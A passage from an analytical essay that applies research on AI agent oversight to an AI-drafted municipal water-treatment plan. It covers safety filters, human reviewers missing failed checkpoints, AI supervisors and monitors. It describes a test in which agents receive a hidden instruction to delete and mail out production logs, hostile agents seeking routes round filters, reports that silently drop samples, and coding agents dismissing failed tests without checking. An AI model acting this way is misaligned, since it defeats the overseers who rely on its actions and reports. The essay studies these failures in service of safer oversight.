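where the sum covers the possible next situations *s*′, *q*(*s*′) is the probability of each, and the maximum covers both the permitted actions and the plausible probabilities. *V* is 1 once harm has occurred and 0 once the agent has halted safely. The method forbids actions one at a time until the risk at the start is within the limit.

In a simulated file system, Baheri and Wei built a filter from 4,000 runs of an agent that never did anything dangerous. They tested seven controllers, six of them based on small language models, for 150 runs each. In about a quarter of the runs, the agent received a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. None of the 1,050 runs with the filter ended in harm, whereas without it the share that did ranged from zero to 84.7%, depending on the controller.

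A simpler method that treated the logged frequencies as the true probabilities gave the unseen hazards a probability of zero. It therefore certified zero risk, but a hostile controller caused harm every time. The new filter treats an action missing from the logs as maximally uncertain, and blocks it if it could lead to harm. This is an attractive way to handle having no record of past failures, but it relies on assumptions that a city would struggle to meet.

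| What the certificate assumes | The same assumption in the water plan |
|---|---|
| The chosen facts capture everything about the past that affects what happens next | The board's list includes the state of the crust |
| Engineers know every possible result of each action, though not its probability | Someone has thought of every way the pipes could react |
| The agent can always halt, and halting is safe | The utility can always return to the old treatment without harm |
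| The environment responds the same way whoever acts | Residents and suppliers don't change their behaviour because an AI system wrote the plan |

Small violations of the first assumption can greatly increase the certified risk. If the past shifts the probabilities of the next step by up to *η*, summing the sizes of all the changes, the certified risk over *T* steps can rise by as much as ½*Tη*. With *T* at 10 and *η* at 0.1, that is a rise of 50 percentage points. Baheri and Wei offer a statistical test that can show when a list of facts is bad, but it can't prove that a list is good.

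Ray (2026) argues in *What Can Be Enforced?* that if such a filter has to act before each irreversible action and must never interfere with an agent that is following the rules, it can enforce only rules whose violation shows up at a definite step. It can enforce "Never transfer more than the daily limit" by refusing the transfer that would exceed the limit. It can't enforce "Follow every payment with a confirmation", because once the payment has gone out, the filter can't retrieve it or make the confirmation happen. Many conditions on plans are like the confirmation rule, including a promise to repair every street the utility digs up.

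Ray also shows that blocking an action can change what the agent tries next, so error rates measured without a filter may not apply once the filter is running. In the file-system test, one model's success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7% because the filter blocked it from changing permissions too early and it went back for the confirmation it had skipped. A hostile agent might instead look for a route the filter doesn't cover.

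In both papers, a filter can meet its safety guarantee by blocking everything. That would merely make a software agent useless, but a water board that blocked everything would keep the city on its old water treatment, which may be more dangerous than changing it.

### Plans that have no safe stopping point

Engineers distinguish *fail-safe* systems, which have a safe state to retreat to, from *fail-operational* systems, which have none (*Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains*, 2023). Some plans also have no safe state. If the utility had to demolish the old treatment works to make room for the new one, it would have nothing to switch back to.

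Before the board rejects such a plan, it could look for a safe way to wait. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, but Hobbs and colleagues note that it can circle, and a spacecraft can stay in a safe orbit. The utility might build the new works on another site and run both for a year. That would be expensive, but it would make it possible to stop.

Finishing a plan is sometimes safer than stopping partway. Abate and colleagues tested their method on a toy car that had to pass a model clock tower at more than 2 metres per second. Near the start, the backup could brake. Further on, braking was no longer certain to stop the car before the tower, and rolling past slowly would break the speed rule. The driver proposed a safe run, which the system stored, and then changed to one that might have been too slow. The system carried out the stored run instead, and the car passed the tower fast enough.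 A half-finished software migration, with records split between the old and new databases, may likewise be worse than either system alone. In that case the plan should name completion as its abort action, and the reviewer should ask for the same proof that it would work.

If neither waiting nor finishing is safe, I think the reviewer should accept a stated commitment in some cases.

 

Banning every plan without an abort action would rule out most surgery. It would also encourage planners to invent abort actions that don't work, which is worse than leaving the entry in the table blank. The plan should mark the step after which nobody can turn back, and the board should decide separately whether to approve that step.

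That decision needs much stronger evidence than a reversible stage does. If a failed commitment would be nine times as bad as a successful one would be good, the board should be at least 90% confident before it goes ahead. Starting from 30% confidence, two independent successes with the strong observable from the earlier calculation would be enough. With the weak observable, the board would need 98 successes, which would take more than seven years at one checkpoint every four weeks.

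The planner also has a reason to put the point of no return too late, because a later date makes every abort condition look timely. The health department could check the date by running the new chemical through old pipes in a laboratory, at several times the normal dose, then switching back to see when the crust no longer recovers.

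## Whether human reviewers notice a failed checkpoint and stop the plan

Suppose the health department gets that date right. In week 4 the 90th-percentile lead level comes back at 9 parts per billion, above the abort threshold, and the utility still has weeks to return safely to the old treatment. But the abort condition is only part of a plan the board approved, and the board can still vote to continue.

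To stop a plan, someone has to notice that a checkpoint has failed and then give the order to stop. Researchers have mostly studied the first step, in experiments where people review the work of AI systems. Some of the best evidence on the second comes from airline pilots, who have written rules for when to abort but rarely follow them.

### Trust in plausible plans

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju recruited 248 people online to supervise an AI assistant on six everyday tasks in a simulation. The assistant, which ran on the now outdated GPT-3.5, wrote a numbered plan and then carried it out step by step. About half the participants could edit the plan, and about half could approve or change each action as it came up. Some could do both and some neither.

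Three of the plans were flawless and three had faults. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers counted participants as right if they trusted a flawless plan or distrusted a faulty one. The ranges in the table cover the four groups.

| Task | Original plan | Participants who judged the plan correctly | Runs that ended correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
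| Exchange currency | Faulty | 11–27% | 0–13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Faulty | 11–21% | 66–78% |
| Book a TV repair | Faulty | 3–10% | 36–52% |
| Set alarms | Flawless | 80–97% | 75–95% |
| Book flights | Flawless | 82–90% | 90–98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Flawless | 75–85% | 3–23% |

Most participants trusted the plan they saw whether it was good or bad, so they misjudged the bad ones. Counting that trust as an error is a bit harsh in the credit card task, where the plan usually worked despite its fault. The currency task is a clearer example of misplaced trust. One step of that plan contained two transactions, but the assistant could perform only one action per step, so it left one out. Every run failed in the two groups that couldn't edit the plan, yet only 11% and 20% of participants distrusted it.

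Editing raised the success rate on that task from zero to 10% and 13%. But on the alarm task, where the plan already worked, editing lowered the rate from 95% to 75% and from 89% to 82%. A board that rewrites a plan it doesn't fully understand could also make the plan worse.

Approving each action during execution looked more promising. In the Japan task, the assistant often picked an itinerary that contradicted the request. Participants who could step in at that point finished correctly 22% or 23% of the time, compared with 3% or 6% for the others. Their task was quite close to reviewing a checkpoint, because they could compare the assistant's choice with a written requirement. More than three quarters of their runs still ended with the wrong result. They were offered only five pence for each good plan or correct result, though, and a water board would probably check more carefully.

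Better displays may not ensure that reviewers notice a failed checkpoint. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 people, on an AI agent that uses a web browser. In the first, people and agent together got 16 of 31 completed attempts wrong. One participant, who was ordering a pizza, believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to the cart. The cart held two, and the order included garlic puffs and fries that weren't part of the task.

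For the last study, the researchers built a display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With this display, people found errors faster (by 0.65 standard deviations), but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (by 0.85 standard deviations). These figures are rough because the study had only 12 participants. They still matter for the proposed rule because a table of milestones and predicted ranges could similarly make a board more comfortable with a bad plan.

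### When the evidence is on the screen

The people in those studies had to find errors themselves, whereas a failed checkpoint alerts reviewers to one. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared the two situations. Each of 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained a fault that made the supplied checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent fault and passed the checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

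Participants readily spotted faults that failed a check, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 that didn't. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the program met its requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond running the supplied checks, but many just reran an example or asked the agent to check its own work.

In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that exposed the fault. In one task, for example, the program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them, so entering a charge and an equal refund would have shown a positive balance instead of zero. But in 5 of the 35 cases the participant didn't realise what the result meant, and in 4 more they saw the problem but failed to fix it.

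The rule should help here because the plan already defines 9 as a bad reading, so the board doesn't have to work that out in week 4. On this evidence, a clear failure to meet a written standard is the easiest kind to notice.

Reviewers may become less likely to notice a failure as a plan goes on. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If the result holds up, reviewers may be prone to missing slow failures like the dissolving crust, where the first bad reading follows months of good ones.

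The study can't show whether people would ignore a failed check, because the software didn't let participants hand in their work until they got a passing result.

### Approval as a habit

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic changed that default for most individual and team users in August 2026. Its post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably routine, so a high approval rate could be sensible. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

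According to Hyrax, a blog that discussed Anthropic's data, testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, but the classifier's rate stayed flat. These figures are second-hand, and Anthropic was testing its own product and justifying a change it had already decided to make.

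The same blog reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, and infers that people read plans carefully but click through individual requests by reflex. That would favour a rule with a few substantial checkpoints over one that requires approval at every step. But a user may reject a plan because they would have done the job another way, so the 39% doesn't show that people catch dangerous plans.

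Interviews gave similar evidence. Several software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they didn't always read an agent's reasoning closely, because it took too much time or there was too much of it. One complained that following it too closely turned them into "more of a maintainer of AI". In the accompanying survey, 50.5% said they set limits before the agent starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026), which interviewed 17 experienced developers, found that they set up controls in advance and planned with the agent, as well as watching it live and reviewing its work afterwards. Practitioners seem to have developed something like abort conditions on their own, though neither study measured whether the limits worked.

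*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes another bias: people agree more readily with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. A board that meets every four weeks is more exposed to this bias than to the effects of facing 50 requests in an afternoon. If the planner attaches a fluent explanation to the reading of 9, the members will read that first. They could instead take a few minutes to write down "stop" or "continue" after seeing only the reading and the abort condition, and then open the planner's explanation.

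### AI supervisors that can step in

If people get tired, another AI system could watch the plan for them. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested how well AI supervisors do this. AI workers handled refunds, cancellations, emails and stock in a simulated online shop. Before every irreversible action, the software paused and showed a supervisor the work so far and the action about to happen. The supervisor could let the action proceed or, once per run, replace it with another. It didn't know whether the run would fail.

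Because the shop is a simulation, the researchers could restore the exact state before an intervention and try both versions. They let the worker continue five times from the replacement action and five times from its original action. The score is

success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

If the worker succeeds in all five attempts with the replacement and in one of five without it, the intervention scores 80 points. This avoids crediting a supervisor for failures that the worker would have corrected anyway.

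The supervisors watched 62 runs that had failed and 25 that had succeeded.

| Supervisor | Intervened in failing runs (of 62) | Average gain in failing runs | Intervened in succeeding runs (of 25) | Average effect in succeeding runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 | 45.5 points | 2 | +0.8 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 | 43.5 points | 3 | +0.8 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 | 35.5 points | 1 | 0.0 points |
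| GPT-6 Luna | 62 | 32.9 points | 8 | +0.8 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 | 30.6 points | 3 | 0.0 points |

All five supervisors stepped in on nearly every failing run and left most of the successful runs alone, although GPT-6 Luna interrupted more of those than the others did. They differed more in what they did once they stepped in. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the better models at explaining a failure afterwards, when it could see the whole run and knew it had failed. On the same 62 runs, the corrections it made afterwards gained 45.2 points, but its live interventions gained only 30.6. In 81% of its live interventions, it made the worker read something, such as a document or an order. The other supervisors did this 41% to 48% of the time and otherwise mostly corrected the action itself. A worker told early on to read something still makes the later decision itself and can repeat its mistake.

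A board that responds to a reading of 9 by ordering more samples makes much the same choice. Ordering samples feels responsible, but the new treatment keeps running.

The unnecessary interventions did almost no damage on average, because the workers usually finished the job anyway. A mistaken return to the old water treatment would do far more damage. Replacements can also make the result worse. In one case from the after-the-fact test, a model changed the amount of a refund, and the worker went from three successes out of five to none.

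A small, openly available model did about as well as any supervisor in the test, which is useful for a water board because a city could probably afford one. The city should choose a model by how well it intervenes during a run, since for at least one model, good explanations of past failures did not predict good interventions. But no people took part in the test, the workers' mistakes were unintentional and occurred in a single simulated shop, and most of the failing runs came from one worker. A supervisor might miss a planner that was trying to deceive it. Board members may also treat the supervisor's silence as approval. It would be safer to let the supervisor call for a stop but never cancel one.

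### Reports that link claims to evidence

Reviewers usually see a report about a checkpoint, and the report may leave out a choice that matters. Suppose an AI agent compiles the week-4 results and drops six of the 50 samples, all from the oldest houses, because the bottles arrived late. The 90th percentile of the rest is 7, so the abort condition doesn't apply. The report gives this figure correctly but doesn't mention the dropped samples.

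Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether AI monitors can find such choices in long records of software work and point to the evidence for them. They built three tests:

- They deleted conditions from a task's written requirements, and the monitor had to find the behaviour in the code that the shortened requirements no longer covered.
- They changed five behaviours in a program so that it contradicted its documentation while every existing test still passed.
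- They took real sessions in which a user had objected to something the agent did, cut the record off before the objection, and asked the monitor to identify the decision. In one example, an agent deleted saved data while cleaning up after a session.

They also developed a program that uses no AI to organise the record by grouping pieces of it into single activities. For an agent's session, each activity contains what the user asked for, what the agent did and how it replied, with a link to the original text for each. The program then connects related activities, and the monitor reads the result instead of the raw record.

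The new method usually improved the eight models' ability to identify decisions and locate evidence. For example, Claude Sonnet 5's score for identifying the decision in real sessions rose from 0.378 to 0.480. But the best score any model achieved was 0.518 out of 1 with the method, compared with 0.513 without it. A board that relied on such a monitor to flag the missing bottles should expect it to overlook many choices of this kind.

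The links may be more useful than the flags. If every figure in the week-4 report linked to a laboratory sheet, a board member could count the sheets and find 44, without knowing any chemistry or trusting the monitor. Sun and colleagues tried their method in five research tasks to illustrate how it could help a user, but they didn't measure whether it helped human reviewers catch more problems.

### Pilots who land anyway

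Airline pilots have a written abort rule for landings. An approach is *stable* if, by a certain height, the aircraft is within set limits for speed, rate of descent and other measures. If it isn't, the crew should *go around*, which means breaking off the landing, climbing and trying again. The rule has observables, ranges, checkpoints and an abort action, and the people applying it are highly trained and aboard the aircraft.

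According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 4% of approaches are unstable, and only around 3% of those end in a go-around. At those rates, about 400 of every 10,000 approaches are unstable, and crews abandon about 12 of those landings and continue the other 388.

This 97% is similar to the approval rate in Claude Code but harder to defend, because all 388 of these approaches had already met the condition for stopping, whereas most commands that a coding agent wants to run are probably safe. Failure to notice is not the main reason crews continue. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Go Around Decision Making & Execution Project* (2017), a paper for a regional safety meeting, describes the research as a study of the psychology of *intentional* non-compliance.

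A crew that continues an unstable approach nearly always lands safely, and each safe landing gives them a reason to think the limit is stricter than necessary. Water boards could conclude the same after waiving a few readings without harm. However, Aviation Week's *Checklist* cites a Foundation study of 16 years of runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway. A decision to go around could have prevented 83% of them, equal to 54% of all accidents. Just over half of the excursions followed a fully stable approach and went wrong only during the landing, so passing the last checkpoint didn't guarantee a safe landing.

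Going around also has risks, and the Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* warns that the industry must understand them before it encourages more go-arounds. A pilot who doubts that the abort action is safer than landing isn't necessarily being reckless, and a water board could have the same doubt about switching back to the old chemical. It is better to settle the question by testing the abort action before an alarm than to leave each crew or board to weigh the risks at the last moment.

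The proposed remedies would change both the rule and how managers and crews treat it. Crews typically check the approach at 1,000 and 500 feet. Premium on Safety (2020), an aviation safety publication, reports that the Foundation's study suggested a final check at 300 feet, since most properly loaded aircraft can still climb away safely from there. Crews may take a limit close to the real point of no return more seriously than one they see broken without consequence, though it leaves them less time to respond. ICAO's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a set of slides from the UN's aviation agency, recommends that managers actively manage the policy and that crews know about it and believe in it. It also suggests regularly including accident statistics in crews' briefings. The 3% figure comes from before anyone could have tried these recommendations together.

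### Making a stop binding

A rule that people follow 3% of the time has little effect, even if its measurements are excellent. In a set of 100 plans, half of them dangerous, the strong observable from the earlier calculation gives a bad reading at the first checkpoint for 40 of the 50 dangerous plans and one of the 50 safe ones. A board that stopped plans as rarely as pilots go around would halt about one of those 40 dangerous plans.

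The city could make the stop automatic. The plan's approval would lapse when the laboratory reported a reading above 8, and the utility would have to start switching back without waiting for a vote. The board could approve the plan again later, but it couldn't prevent the stop by postponing a meeting. Some software already works this way, and if the figures from Anthropic's tests are right, an automatic check can be far more reliable than a tired person.

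An automatic stop also halts safe plans when an alarm is false. This is acceptable with the strong observable, which would halt one safe plan for every 40 dangerous ones. An automatic stop would make no sense for the lead alarm set half a part above the prediction, because that alarm would have sounded in 92% of healthy networks by week 7. An automatic stop is therefore worth having only when the measurement rarely gives false alarms and someone has tested the abort action. Other alarms could require the board to meet.

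People can also get around an automatic stop by disputing the measurement. If a reading above 8 ends the plan, somebody will want to discard the highest samples or send them to a second laboratory. The health department should write down beforehand which samples count and who may order a retest. Repeated stops can also return the decision to a person. Claude Code goes back to asking its user if the classifier blocks three commands in a row or 20 in a session, which is when the classifier is blocking the most.

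Another option is to give the decision to someone who didn't approve the plan, such as the city's health officer or a committee like those that monitor clinical trials. That person has no earlier decision to defend. If either the officer or the board could order a stop alone, and each independently acted on a bad reading as often as Anthropic's testers blocked a dangerous command, the chance of a stop would be

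1 − 0.864² ≈ 25%

The figure for two reviewers is better than 13.6% but still poor, and it is optimistic because two people who read the same explanation from the planner will tend to make the same mistake. The right to stop a plan also needs to come with protection for whoever uses it. Either pilot can call a go-around, yet crews still continue most unstable approaches. An outside reviewer may know less about the plan, and may stop it too readily if people will blame them for sick children but not for a delay that keeps a worse treatment in use.

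The mildest option lets the board continue if it publishes a written reason. This leaves room for judgement when the alarm is probably false or stopping would do harm, but the board could easily find a reason to continue when it should stop. The coding agents in *FEATUREARC* dismissed most of their failed tests as unrelated or already present and seldom checked whether they were. A board under pressure could likewise blame a failed checkpoint on laboratory error without checking.

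A waiver would be more useful if it had to include its own prediction. If the board blames the laboratory, it could have a second laboratory test the other half of each sample within a week, and the waiver would expire unless the new result was below 8. A second waiver for the same reason would need the health officer's signature. This would take staff time and at least one extra round of tests, and the city would have to collect enough water from each tap to fill two bottles.
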